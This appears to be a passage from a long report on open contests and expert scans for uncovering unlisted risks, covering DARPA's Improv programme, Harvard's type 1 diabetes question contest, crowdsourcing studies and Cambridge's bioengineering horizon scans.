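Duplicates are also weaker evidence that experts dismissed a danger too quickly. If a hundred people name the danger after asking the same model, the organiser has learned only what that model outputs. Duplicates do suggest that attackers could find the same bug by asking that model, which is why the kernel's maintainers no longer keep such bugs secret. But they don't show how thoroughly anyone has searched.

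Using AI does not by itself make entrants alike. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that engineers at the security company Aisle used their own AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in roughly a year, more than any other group or individual has found. Many other people were using AI models to search the same code. Stenberg credits Aisle's skilled people as well as its tools. Aisle's record fits poorly with the idea that each searcher soon stops finding bugs, which Maillart and colleagues based on data from 2016 and earlier. A team that keeps improving its tools may in effect become a new participant every few months.

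An organiser who wants to know how many separate searches a contest has produced would therefore have to ask entrants which tools they used and what they added. It would also help to put the contest's question to popular models before opening and publish their answers as ideas already known, much as DEF CON's organisers handed out a list of known techniques in 2023. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) quotes similar advice from Torvalds, who told bug hunters to assume that somebody else has already found whatever the AI found, and to "add some real value" on top of it.

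## DARPA's open call for improvised threats and its grand challenges

In March 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research for the US military, asked the public how somebody could turn ordinary products into a threat that the military did not expect. This was a much vaguer task than bug hunting, where participants know which software to search. The programme, called Improv, came much closer to an open search for missing risks than DARPA's better-known prize races.

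### What the grand challenges tested

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross a desert course fastest. Nobody won, and the best vehicle covered about 7 of roughly 140 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles with a ten-hour limit. Teams received the route as a file of coordinates two hours before the start. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

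The race was a very good way to solve a problem, but DARPA had chosen the problem and the measure of success before it invited anyone, so the teams could surprise it only with their solutions. Even the failure in 2004 was informative, because everyone could see how far each vehicle had got. A contest for unknown threats has no comparable measure of progress. If it produces nothing new, the organisers can't tell whether their list was complete or the entrants looked in the wrong places.

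The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, had a similar design. Teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help, and the organisers scored the systems using flaws they had planted in real programs. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. But DARPA had asked for software flaws, and nothing suggests that any of these was a new type.

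DARPA's other prizes also began with a named problem. *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative* (Prabhakar, 2016) lists contests to build robots for disaster relief, to model the spread of a mosquito-borne disease, and to automate cyber defence. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, said the cyber contest addressed the familiar problem that people typically took months or years to find and fix a software bug.

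### Who could enter Improv, and how DARPA paid them

DARPA had long relied on a small group of technical experts to predict what adversaries might do. According to DARPA's *Mining Everyday Technologies to Anticipate Possibilities* (2016), the agency no longer thought this was enough. The programme manager, John Main, said so many powerful technologies were on sale that "any group of experts only covers a small slice of the available possibilities". DARPA therefore invited ideas from engineers, biologists, information technologists and others, including skilled hobbyists without professional credentials.

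DARPA's *Improv* solicitation (2016) asked for prototypes, built mainly from commercially available technology, that could threaten military operations, equipment or personnel. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts BAA for Improv program* reports that this technology could be almost anything on sale, from mobile phones to specialised salvage equipment. Entrants could modify and combine products in any legal way. DARPA was particularly interested in equipment from non-military fields such as construction, transport and shipping.

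DARPA officials refused to give examples of the projects they wanted, for fear of influencing the entries, according to Popular Science's *New DARPA Program Wants You To Turn Hoverboards And BB-8s Into Weapons*. OpenAI gave one example in its Preparedness Challenge, about persuasion, and most of the entries were also about persuasion. DARPA's only hint pointed entrants towards trades that defence experts probably knew least about, and left them to find the danger. An organiser who wants unfamiliar ideas would do well to copy this approach.

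Popular Science also gives the length and funding of the paid stages:

| Stage | What happened | Time | Maximum funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Entrants described the idea in two pages | Due 13 April 2016 | None |
| Full proposal | DARPA encouraged proposals from the abstracts it liked | Due 25 May 2016 | None |
| Feasibility study | Entrants refined their ideas and competed to build them | 30 days | $40,000 |
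| Prototype | The chosen entrants built a simple working version | 75 days | $70,000 |
| Evaluation | DARPA tested some of the prototypes in detail | A short period | $20,000 |

The study and the building work add up to 105 days. In its launch statement, DARPA described getting from concept to prototype in about 90 days. By October, it put the figure at about 100.

Paying in stages saves money on ideas that don't work out. If DARPA had funded 20 studies, 8 prototypes and 4 evaluations at the maximum rates, it would have spent $1.44 million. Taking all 20 ideas through every stage would have cost $2.6 million. These project counts are invented because DARPA does not appear to have published the real ones.

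Improv's staged payments could also help with novelty, because someone with an untested idea could enter with two pages and, if DARPA liked them, get paid to test the idea. Teams in the desert race had to find the money for a vehicle first, and only the winner collected the prize. OpenAI's judges rewarded proofs of concept, which helped entrants who already had one.

The paperwork may have put off some of the people DARPA most wanted. DARPA had changed its purchasing rules so that applicants didn't have to be defence contractors, but the solicitation still came with six templates, including ones for a management plan, a cost spreadsheet and a statement of work. On 28 April, with full proposals due in four weeks, DARPA replaced several sections of the solicitation and the template for the statement of work. Unlike contractors, hobbyists usually don't have staff to deal with this.

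In its announcements, DARPA emphasises speed and low cost. It doesn't mention checking entries against threats its own experts had already listed, so it is unclear how much an entrant gained by proposing something new.

### What is known about the results

DARPA planned to finish Improv by the end of 2016. Main said the agency might or might not publish the results but would use them to guide its research on protecting against future threats, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Invites Techies to Turn Off-the-Shelf Products Into Weapons*.

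DARPA does not appear to have said since then how many people entered, how many were hobbyists, which ideas it funded, or whether any prototype worked. It also has not publicly credited Improv with changing any defence. DARPA's undated programme page, *Improv*, gives only the goals, which included developing countermeasures and examples of what people could build from easily obtained technology.

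DARPA ran a second programme. The *Improv 2* page describes a plan to examine small systems made from commercial parts, open-source software and easy-to-make components. The page lists the programme as complete but gives no dates or findings.

DARPA's decision to run Improv 2 is weak evidence that the first programme found something important. DARPA may have continued because the prototypes exposed gaps in its defences, or because cheap systems looked useful to US forces. The second explanation fits a little better, because the description of Improv 2 refers to the systems' potential "to provide useful military capability", while the original solicitation referred to threats.

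DARPA has disclosed more about a search with a defined target. MeriTalk's *DARPA Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering Bug Bounty Program Highlights Security Successes* reports that more than 580 researchers spent 13,000 hours attacking secure hardware designs in the agency's first bug bounty, in 2020. DARPA had good news to announce, because it concluded that the bounty had "proved the value" of the designs. Still, publishing the number of people who entered Improv would hardly have helped an attacker either.

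Improv can't be scored on the five-part test for a new risk category. DARPA would have had the most reason to hide the most original threat, so its silence is equally consistent with a great success and with familiar proposals about drones. The programme is useful as a contest design, but it provides no evidence of how many new categories such a contest finds.

### What a working prototype proves

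A written scenario makes several claims, and a judge has to believe all of them. Suppose an entrant writes that a cheap gadget could open most of the garage doors in a town. The signal must be strong enough, the doors must accept it, and an ordinary person must be able to build the gadget. If the judge is 80% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, the judge should be about 51% sure of the scenario (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Opening a door with the gadget in front of the judge would confirm all three claims, at least for that door.

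Improv's limits on time and money made success more informative. If a hobbyist could build a working threat in 15 weeks with at most $110,000, a small hostile group probably could too. DARPA would have learned less from a failure, because a real adversary might have years and a larger team.

A prototype also helps show whether a threat differs in kind from known ones, though not whether anyone would want to use it. Judges reading a scenario have to guess whether existing safeguards would stop the threat, but with a prototype they can test those safeguards and then use the same device to test a new one. DARPA planned to have military labs help with its final evaluations, which could also have shown whether a device that worked on a bench would work in bad weather or against alert soldiers.

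Requiring a prototype limits the kinds of threat a contest can find. One of OpenAI's winners described a financial crisis, which can't be prototyped, and neither can most slow damage to society. Improv's entrants also had to obey the law, which attackers can ignore. For dangers that nobody can safely or legally build, an organiser would have to accept weaker evidence, such as a simulation or a test of whichever claim in the scenario looks most doubtful.

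### When a good entry is dangerous

A contest that finds a real new threat may reveal it to people who would use it. Prototypes make this information hazard worse than scenarios do, because a tested design gives an attacker the idea and also saves most of the work of developing it.

Main answered that adversaries are clever and that "if something can be figured out, it will be figured out", so DARPA should get there first. This is reasonable for obvious ideas, but it fits badly with his reason for holding an open call, which was that any group of experts covers only a small slice of the possibilities. If so, the same is true of any group of attackers, who may take years to reach some ideas. The more original an entry is, the less likely attackers are to have it already, so publication is most dangerous for the entries that a contest for new risks is meant to find.

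Duplicate submissions can help an organiser decide what to keep secret, as they did for the Linux kernel's maintainers. Secrecy protects very little if many people independently submit the same idea, or if popular AI models readily produce it. If only one person submits an idea and the models don't produce it, secrecy may give defenders several extra years.

Keeping the results secret doesn't remove the hazard. The call encourages thousands of people to think about weapons, and rejected entrants still have their ideas and perhaps a grievance. A sudden change in security at military bases could also reveal what the organisers had learned.

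### Rules for keeping and sharing entries

OpenAI promised at the launch of its contest to publish novel ideas, but DARPA made no such promise for Improv. A promise to publish attracts people who want credit, but it may put off careful entrants who think their ideas are dangerous. The titles OpenAI published can be roughly compared with earlier lists of threats, but nobody outside the government can make that comparison for Improv.

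Organisers have several ways to limit the danger, and each has a price:

| Rule | What it guards against | Cost in participation | Cost in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private submission: only the organiser and judges see entries | Attackers reading the entries | Entrants get less credit and can't build on each other's ideas | Outsiders can't judge whether the ideas were new or the judges were any good |
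| Staged disclosure: people who can build a safeguard see the idea first, and the public sees it later | Attackers learning of a threat before there is a defence | Entrants have to wait for credit | Outside checks come late, or never if the organiser keeps postponing |
| Screened entrants: the organiser checks who people are before admitting them | Entrants who might misuse or leak what they learn | Many outsiders can't pass the checks or won't try | Entrants can check each other's work, but may all think alike |

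Staged disclosure, familiar from private bug reports, works less well for physical products. A software company can send a fix to every user, but nobody can repair every drone or radio already sold. If the organiser sets a deadline for publication, it may pass before a defence exists, but without a deadline the organiser can withhold the threat indefinitely.

Screening reduces participation least when it comes late. Anyone could send a short abstract, and the organiser would check only the people it wanted to pay to build something. Improv's stages would have suited this approach well. For the programme's introductory webcast, DARPA required viewers who were not US citizens to file a form, and it prohibited recording and classified material (DARPA, 2016). But these rules applied to the webcast, and it is not clear what checks the eventual builders had to pass.

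There is a good case for being more open than DARPA was. The people who need to act on a threat may run a port or make a household product, and they can't guard against something they haven't heard of. Future entrants can't avoid repeating old ideas if those ideas are secret. Secrecy also lets an organiser call a contest a success without showing that it found anything, or keep a discovery for its own use. This last concern applies especially to a military agency, since a new threat to its forces may also be a weapon they could use.

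An organiser can answer part of this case without describing any threats, by publishing how many entries it received, how many matched a list its experts had sealed beforehand, and how many led to a new test or safeguard. A reviewer with security clearance could check those figures. Publishing them would not warn the port, but it would show whether the contest had worked.

Organisers can also talk openly about safeguards that cover many threats at once. Prabhakar told the Senate that some of DARPA's basic research might help to "counter categories of risk hardly imaginable today". One project in her testimony is a handheld device that identifies a range of infectious diseases in 30 to 45 minutes. The device could be useful in an outbreak whatever the cause, and discussing it publicly gives little help to attackers. But a broad safeguard works only against threats that have something in common,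 so it may do nothing about a danger unlike the others.

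## Harvard's contest for new questions about type 1 diabetes

An open call in medicine is much better documented than DARPA's Improv. In 2010 Harvard University invited people inside and outside it to answer the question "What do we not know to cure type 1 diabetes?" In this disease, the immune system destroys the beta cells of the pancreas, which make the insulin that controls blood sugar. The organisers wanted questions that specialists had not thought to ask, so they couldn't say in advance what a good entry would look like. Anyone looking for missing risks faces the same difficulty.

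### Who entered

Harvard Catalyst, a centre at the medical school that tries to turn laboratory findings into treatments faster, ran the contest for six weeks with InnoCentive, a company that hosts online prize contests. Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), who helped design the contest, describe it in *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School*. Entrants had to define a problem or hypothesis about any aspect of type 1 diabetes, from its molecular causes to patients' daily care. They did not need to solve it or have the means to study it. Twelve winners split $30,000 equally.

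The invitation reached more than 250,000 people. Of these, 779 opened the contest page and 163 entered, or about one for every 1,500 invited. They sent in 195 submissions, of which 150 remained after duplicates and incomplete entries were removed. Entrants reported spending an average of 27 hours each, so the $30,000 drew about 4,400 hours of work.

The call attracted few specialists but many people with close experience of type 1 diabetes. Only 9% of the respondents said they had intimate knowledge of the disease, while 47% had some knowledge and 42% were new to the subject. About one American in a thousand has type 1 diabetes, but 46% of the respondents had it themselves or had a friend or relative with it. Although the invitation went to many people, 41% of the submissions came from Harvard's own staff and students.

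### Comparing the entries with published research

The organisers tested novelty with a tool that medicine already had. Librarians at the US National Library of Medicine label each article they index with 10 to 15 terms from a standard vocabulary of more than 25,000 Medical Subject Headings. Two articles on similar topics will share many headings, and two on different topics will share few. The test had three steps:

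1. A professional medical librarian assigned headings to the 150 submissions, as if they were articles. Together they covered 732 headings.
2. The researchers drew 150 articles on type 1 diabetes at random from the library's database and counted the headings that appeared in both sets. They repeated this 1,000 times with fresh articles and took the average.
3. They then compared two random sets of 150 diabetes articles with each other, again 1,000 times.

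The third step shows how much overlap to expect when nobody is trying to be original. Any two collections differ to some extent, so the second step's result would mean little without this baseline.

| Sets compared | Average number of shared headings | Total headings reported | Shared headings as a share of the total | Share if each shared heading counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions and articles | 208 | 1,452 | 14% | 17% |
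| Articles and other articles | 306 | 1,440 | 21% | 27% |

The last column is there because the reported totals seem to count each shared heading twice. The submissions' 732 headings plus 720 for a typical set of articles make exactly 1,452, and two sets of 720 make 1,440. With or without the double counting, the submissions had about a third fewer headings in common with the articles than the articles had with each other.

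Guinan and colleagues conclude that the submissions had quite a different focus from existing research. That is a fair reading and more than OpenAI or DARPA offered, but submissions can differ in focus for bad reasons as well as good ones. An implausible proposal, such as treating diabetes with music lessons, would share almost no headings with the literature and would make the contest look more novel. Patients might also write more about daily care than researchers do, which would change the mix of headings even if nurses already knew every question the patients raised.

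The test can also miss new ideas, because headings record a text's topics, not its claims. A proposal that contradicted the accepted view of the immune system's role could have the same headings as an article defending that view. Each comparison also used only 150 articles, so a heading missing from that sample might still appear in thousands of other articles.

The larger problem for finding new categories is that the test describes the whole collection, so it can show that a crowd is looking in different places from the experts, but not which entries are new. A later paper, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), gave each submission its own novelty score. The score was the fraction of all possible pairs of the submission's headings that had never appeared together in any of about 21 million articles published since 1855. A submission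 with 12 headings has 66 pairs, so if six of them were new, its score would be 9%.

This version compares each idea with nearly the whole medical literature and scores it higher if it combines familiar subjects in a new way. The trombone proposal would still score very high. An organisation could use the same method on risks if it labelled its threat list and the contest entries with the same vocabulary. Somebody would still have to judge whether each unusual entry was plausible.

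### Choosing among 150 ideas

Harvard Catalyst recruited 142 members of the medical school's faculty as judges. It chose both senior and junior researchers from each of three groups: those who worked on type 1 diabetes, those who had only co-written papers with such specialists, and those in unrelated fields. Each judge scored 15 randomly assigned submissions, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Judges and entrants did not know each other's identities.

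The groups disagreed about which ideas were best. Only four submissions made the top 10% for any two of the six groups. Much of this disagreement may be due to chance rather than differences in expertise. There were 2,130 evaluations across six groups and 150 submissions, or only two or three per submission from each group, so one harsh judge could keep an idea out of a group's top 10%.

Guinan and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if three randomly chosen reviewers had assessed each submission, as is common for grants, and there had been enough money for the top 10%. The idea that ranked first overall would have won funding 81% of the time, and the fifth-ranked idea 56% of the time. For ideas ranked sixth to fifteenth, the chance fell from 44% to about 26%. If the chances fall evenly within each range, only about seven of the overall top 15 would have won funding on average.

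These figures measure agreement with the full panel, and nobody knows whether the full panel was right. The panel had 142 judges, but each submission received only about 14 scores, so the ranking was less reliable than the panel's size suggests. Still, the calculation shows how much a small panel's choices depend on luck. If a contest for missing risks gives each entry to three judges and keeps the top tenth, it will probably discard many entries that a second panel would have chosen.

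### Whether experts mark down new ideas

Adding judges reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a bias they share. Boudreau and colleagues used the 2,130 scores to look for such a bias. Their paper does not name Harvard or the exact disease, but the numbers of judges, submissions and prizes match those of Harvard's contest.

Judges were harsher on ideas closer to their own work. Those who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 10, than those who had. The researchers also used subject headings to compare each submission with each judge's own publications. Judges scored the most distant submissions 1.1 points higher than the closest ones, or 0.86 points higher after allowing for how generous each judge was. Since the organisers had assigned submissions at random, the difference in expertise probably caused the difference in scores.

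Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of the faults in a proposal. If so, specialists' low scores are informative, and averaging in the opinions of people who cannot see those faults may not improve the result. But in the 2013 article, three of the same researchers credited the wide range of judges with bringing forward ideas that an ordinary review might have lost. Both could be true, because a broad panel may rescue good ideas and also overlook faults in bad ones.

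The direction of this effect may also depend on how the judging works. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a 2015 study by Danielle Li, which found that applicants for US National Institutes of Health grants were more likely to win if they had cited the work of a grant committee member. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, while Harvard's judges worked alone and did not see names.

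The second finding, that judges gave the most novel submissions lower scores, matters more for a search for unknown risks. After adjusting for differences between submissions, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel submission would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel submissions, a little more novelty raised the score. The researchers attribute the penalty to experts misreading unfamiliar ideas because they judge them by what they know about familiar ones. Adding judges or making entries anonymous would not correct an error that all the judges share.

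This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about closeness. The researchers could assign judges to submissions at random, but they couldn't randomize how novel each submission was. They adjusted for a long list of features, including topic, length and the entrant's publication record. They had the information to do this only for entrants from Harvard, which left 689 scores on roughly 50 submissions. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrank to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers argue that other differences between the submissions had hidden the penalty. They also accept that very novel ideas may be worse on average, in which case the judges were right to score them lower.

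The contest therefore gives some reason to suspect that experts undervalue the most unfamiliar ideas, but doesn't prove it. Boudreau and colleagues suggest telling judges how novel each proposal is and warning them about the limits of their own knowledge. Both precautions would be easy to take in a contest to find missing risks, where experts may well find a truly new danger far-fetched at first.

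### The winning questions

The Harvard Gazette's *Challenge of finding a cure* describes all twelve winning ideas. Some came from people a grant committee would never have heard from. Kevin Dolan, who worked in human resources at the medical school and had type 1 diabetes, wanted insulin pumps that measured sugar directly in the blood. Megan Blewett, an undergraduate studying chemistry, asked how the immune system interacts with fatty molecules called lipids. An anonymous patient with an uncommon form of diabetes proposed replacing the division into type 1 and type 2 with a finer scale based on three measurements.

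Other winners had closer ties to the subject. Two were endocrinologists, the specialists who treat diabetes, and a third studied the cells the disease destroys. James Mulvihill, who asked for a way to measure blood sugar without breaking the skin, had been chief executive of the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, a leading charity in the field.

His idea was hardly a new question, because companies had been trying to build such a monitor for years. Several other winners also proposed a device or a treatment, although the organisers had asked for gaps in knowledge. People seem to find it easier to describe something they want than something nobody knows, so a contest for unknown risks may also attract proposals for safeguards and policies.

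The best evidence that the contest reached ideas outside the normal channels comes from two entrants from elsewhere in medicine. Srinivas Viswanathan, a medical student, noticed on a surgery rotation that many patients no longer had diabetes after a gastric bypass. He read that the operation could change how much insulin the pancreas can make, and asked whether it might show how to replace lost beta cells. David Friedman, a kidney specialist, asked whether parts of the immune system that respond to allergens and parasites also play a role in diabetes. He said that such ideas would usually seem "too speculative for funding through typical channels".

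Viswanathan's idea built on a published observation, so it was closer to an idea nobody had listed than to one nobody had imagined. Friedman linked his idea to thinking about the contest, and it is unclear whether any diabetes specialist had already had it. Guinan and colleagues did not publish separate novelty figures for the winners, so it is also unclear whether the panel chose the submissions that made the collection look so different from the literature.

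### The funded teams

Harvard's diabetes experts combined the winning questions into five themes, and the Leona M. and Harry B. Helmsley Charitable Trust put up $1 million for research on them. Software then searched the publications of the medical school's faculty for people with relevant skills, whether or not they had worked on diabetes. It found more than 1,000. Harvard Catalyst emailed them about the grants and also sent the names of possible teammates to a randomly chosen half.

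Thirty-one teams applied for grants of $150,000. The software had identified 23 of their leaders, 14 of whom had no significant background in type 1 diabetes. A conventional panel, mostly diabetes specialists, chose seven teams, five of which had a leader or co-leader who was new to the field.

This is good evidence that money and a personal invitation can bring scientists into a new field. It is weaker evidence that the winning questions were valuable, because nobody tested whether the same emails and $1 million would have attracted as many newcomers to questions written by diabetes experts.

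The projects were also only loosely related to the questions. One winner, Danwei Huangfu, had suggested connecting living beta cells to an electronic insulin pump, and one of the seven projects on Harvard Medical School's list was an attempt to engineer cells that monitor blood sugar. But none of the project descriptions mentions gastric bypass, the finer scale for classifying diabetes, or another winner's search for traces of microbes in patients' genes. Grouping the questions into themes made them attractive to more researchers, but it may have removed what was unusual about some of them.

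The funding would count as uptake on the five-part test for a new risk category, but it is harder to say whether it led to anything. When the grants were announced, Guinan called assembling the teams "an important metric of success". The 2013 article reported that the teams were at work but gave no results.

### Outsiders' ideas against professionals' ideas

The Harvard test compared the submissions with published articles, which had already undergone years of work and review. A fairer test would give outsiders and professionals the same task and have judges score the answers without knowing who wrote them. *The Value of Crowdsourcing* (Poetz and Schreier, 2012) reports such a test of ideas for baby products. The manufacturer, which Rotterdam School of Management identifies as MAM, collected ideas from its own professionals and from a user contest, and its executives scored them all.

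The users' ideas scored significantly higher for novelty and customer benefit, and somewhat lower for feasibility, though most ideas from both groups were rated well on feasibility. Users also supplied a disproportionate share of the very best ideas for novelty and customer benefit, which matters more than the averages to an organiser looking for a few exceptional entries.

The result may not carry over to technical subjects. Parents are experts of a kind on baby products, because they use them every day and can easily see what is missing. The closest later test in medicine had a different result. In *Crowdsourcing research questions in science*, Beck, Brasseur and colleagues (2022) compared medical research questions from the public with questions from the proceedings of academic conferences. According to a summary by ESMT Berlin, where one of the researchers works, scientists who did not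 know the source rated the public's questions as less novel and less scientifically important on average, but rated their practical value as similar or higher.

After the researchers had screened the public's questions, the best 20% beat the professionals' questions on every measure. Comparing the top fifth of one group with the whole of another would make almost any crowd look good, but the comparison is less unequal than it sounds because a question that reaches a conference has already survived some selection. The most likely lesson is that an open call on a technical subject will bring in many questions that specialists have already asked and a minority worth having. The organiser has to be able to tell them apart, which Harvard's experience with reviewers suggests is the hard part.

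Patients can also contribute through a more structured process with no prize. In *Setting research priorities for Type1 diabetes*, Gadsby, Snow and colleagues describe how a British partnership collected unanswered questions about treatment from patients, carers and health professionals and narrowed them to a top ten. *The top 10 priorities in adults living with type 1 diabetes* (2024), from a similar partnership in Ireland and the United Kingdom, included artificial intelligence and women's health as new themes. Artificial intelligence was added because the technology had changed, but women's health was not a new subject, so even a careful process that consults patients can leave an important topic off its list for years.

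### Solvers from distant fields

Harvard's organisers had reason to expect good ideas from outsiders. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) had studied 166 scientific problems that 26 companies posted on InnoCentive, usually after their own laboratories had failed to solve them. Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable answers, 39 of them from winners. They asked how far the problem was from each person's field, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Women, whom the researchers treated as outsiders to the scientific establishment, were also 23.4% more likely to win than men, though only seven of the winners in the survey were women.

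The finding about distance is weak evidence that outsiders make better problem solvers, though people often cite this study as proof. The 3.3% figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the effect became slightly smaller and missed even that standard (p = 0.11). Solvers also rated their own distance from the problem, and winning may have affected how they remembered it.

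The companies' own specialists had already failed to solve these problems, so the usual approaches had mostly been tried before any outsider saw the problems. The result therefore applies best where experts are stuck. A search for missing risks resembles this situation only if experts have already listed every risk they can think of.

In the survey, 72.5% of winners said they had based their entry at least partly on an existing solution, their own or somebody else's. Someone from another field may therefore be useful mainly because people in that field have already dealt with the problem. Outsiders could help find unlisted risks for the same reason, since a danger unknown in one industry may be familiar in another.

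A later experiment with a better design supports this idea. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, recruited 213 roofers, carpenters and inline skaters, who all need comfortable safety gear. Each person proposed improvements to all three groups' gear, so everyone was an insider on one task and an outsider on two. Differences in talent or motivation therefore could not explain the result.

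Participants' ideas for another group's gear were substantially more novel than their ideas for their own, but less ready for immediate use. The gain in novelty was larger when the two activities were less alike, and it was strongest among the most novel ideas. All three groups shared the same underlying problem, so the experiment supports asking people who face a similar danger in a different setting, but it did not test asking people with no relevant experience.

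Such people can help only if they understand the question. Guinan, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard researchers experiment with open innovation*, thinks people are "surprisingly inept" at putting a question so that others can help with it. For a different contest, on a problem in immunology, Guinan and Lakhani removed the biology and presented the genetic data as strings of letters, so that programmers could work on it. The best entries were faster and more accurate than a standard program from the National Institutes of Health. The organisers could translate the problem this way because they knew exactly what they wanted the programmers to compute. An organiser looking for unknown risks can describe the system in plain words, but can't describe a danger that nobody has identified yet.

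## Expert horizon scans of biological engineering and the case of mirror bacteria

Specialists usually run a horizon scan, rather than a contest, to find emerging dangers in their field. Researchers at Cambridge led two scans of biological engineering, published in 2017 and 2020. Neither scan's final list included mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet and which might cause untreatable infections. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about them in the journal *Science*.

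### How the 2020 scan worked

Both scans adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see how the group answered, and then answer again. Anonymity stops a famous professor from swaying everyone else, and the second round lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, used a newer variant called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Delphi panels often work entirely by questionnaire and aim for agreement. Under IDEA the experts also talk to each other, and nobody presses them to agree. The scan had four steps:

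1. A panel of six recruited 38 experts from six continents, about 60% of them natural scientists and the rest from the humanities and social sciences. Each expert sent in two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact". After merging duplicates, the organisers had 83.
2. Each expert privately scored every issue from 0 to 1,000 on likelihood, impact and novelty taken together, without giving any two issues the same score. They also said whether they had heard of each issue before. The 41 issues with the highest scores went through.
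3. In October 2019, 25 of the experts met in Cambridge and discussed each of the 41 issues for about ten minutes. At least two people had researched each issue beforehand in the role of "cynics", and whoever had proposed it stayed silent until three others had spoken.
4. After each discussion the experts scored the issue again, still anonymously. The organisers combined the scores and kept the top 20.

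Some experts score more generously than others, so the organisers adjusted each score by subtracting that expert's average and dividing by the spread (standard deviation) of that expert's scores. Suppose two experts both give an issue 800. If the first averages 700 with a spread of 100, the adjusted score is 1. If the second averages 400 with a spread of 200, it is 2, because 800 is more unusual for that expert.

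The second round changed the results a great deal. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the private scoring. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation works. But some of the change may have occurred because 13 of the 38 experts missed the workshop, so their opinions counted only in the first round.

Discussion had much less effect on novelty. On average, 71% of the experts had already heard of a given issue on the shortlist, and 69% had heard of a given issue on the final list. The organisers had asked for issues that were not "already well known", yet only about 12 of the 38 experts had not heard of a typical winner. A scan like this is good at sharing what some members already know, but it is less clear that it produces much that is new to all of them.

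As one remedy, the organisers secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Four of the nine issues they submitted (44%) made the final list, compared with 24% of all 83. Most of the group already knew two of their issues, but on average only 61% had heard of the others. Four successes are too few to prove anything, and the organisers may have picked two unusually inventive people. Still, the result suggests that experts have stranger ideas than they normally submit, and will submit them if asked.

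### Comparing the lists of 2017 and 2020

The earlier scan followed nearly the same procedure. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), 27 experts from the UK and the US listed 70 issues, cut them to 34, and settled on 20. Participants got a worked example showing one topic at five levels of detail and were asked to aim for the middle level. Very broad topics tend to score well but are too vague to act on.

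If two groups of experts search the same field and come back with the same list, they have probably found most of what such groups can find. If the lists hardly overlap, a third group would probably add a lot more. The published lists overlap like this:

| 2017 list | 2020 list | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and human therapies produced in plants | Edible vaccines produced in plants | Close |
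| New makers disrupting the drug market | Drug development and manufacturing in many small sites | Close |
| Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population | Gene drives in agriculture | Close |
| 3D-printed body parts | Replacement organs from pigs | Loose |
| Artificial photosynthesis and carbon capture | Better carbon sequestration | Loose |
| Therapies based on the body's microbes | Engineering the microbes on farms | Loose |
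| Defence agencies' research | Malicious use of advanced neurochemistry | Loose |
| Information security in automated laboratories | Outsourcing experiments to automated laboratories | Loose |

Ecologists have a formula for this situation, called capture-recapture. Suppose an ecologist nets 20 fish from a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later the ecologist nets another 20 and finds marks on four. A fifth of the second catch is marked, so the 20 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish, and the pond holds around 100. In general:

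total ≈ (size of first list × size of second list) ÷ number on both lists

The three close matches give an estimate of 20 × 20 ÷ 3, or about 133 issues. Including the loose matches lowers it to 20 × 20 ÷ 8, or 50. A stricter reader might not count gene drives as a match, because the 2017 entry is largely about ways of limiting their spread and the 2020 entry is about farm pests. That would leave two close matches and raise the estimate to 200.

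The estimate of 50 is too low to be the total number of issues the experts could think of, because the 2020 group alone had listed 83. The formula assumes that every issue is equally likely to be picked, but both groups chose their final 20 by the same criteria, so an issue that suited those criteria had a good chance of being picked twice. This raises the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Other problems push the estimate up. Participants in 2020 were looking for novel issues, and anything on the 2017 list had been in print for two years. They also used a wider definition of bioengineering, which allowed two issues that the 2017 definition would have excluded: electronic probes that imitate nerve cells, and the governance of drugs and devices that improve thinking. The set of possible issues had also grown, since all the research behind the nerve-cell probes dated from the three years between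 the scans. Half the 2020 participants had taken part in 2017, and they may have repeated their old ideas or deliberately avoided them.

Nobody knows how large these errors are, so the estimate is only an illustration. A better version would give two groups the same definition in the same month, keep them apart, and compare their full lists before anyone selected from them. A contest organiser could do this with two small panels before opening the contest. Like the Good-Turing estimate, though, the result would cover only what such panels can think of.

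Kemp and colleagues attribute the differences between the two lists to the wider definition, the new participants (who came from more countries and included more social scientists), and changes in research and the world. Chance probably played some part too. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement among the scorers in the first round of the 2017 scan on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and got 0.15. They call this substantial, and it is well above what random scoring would produce, but it is low. Averaging over twenty or so scorers reduces the effect of much of the disagreement, but a similar group would probably still have chosen some different issues.

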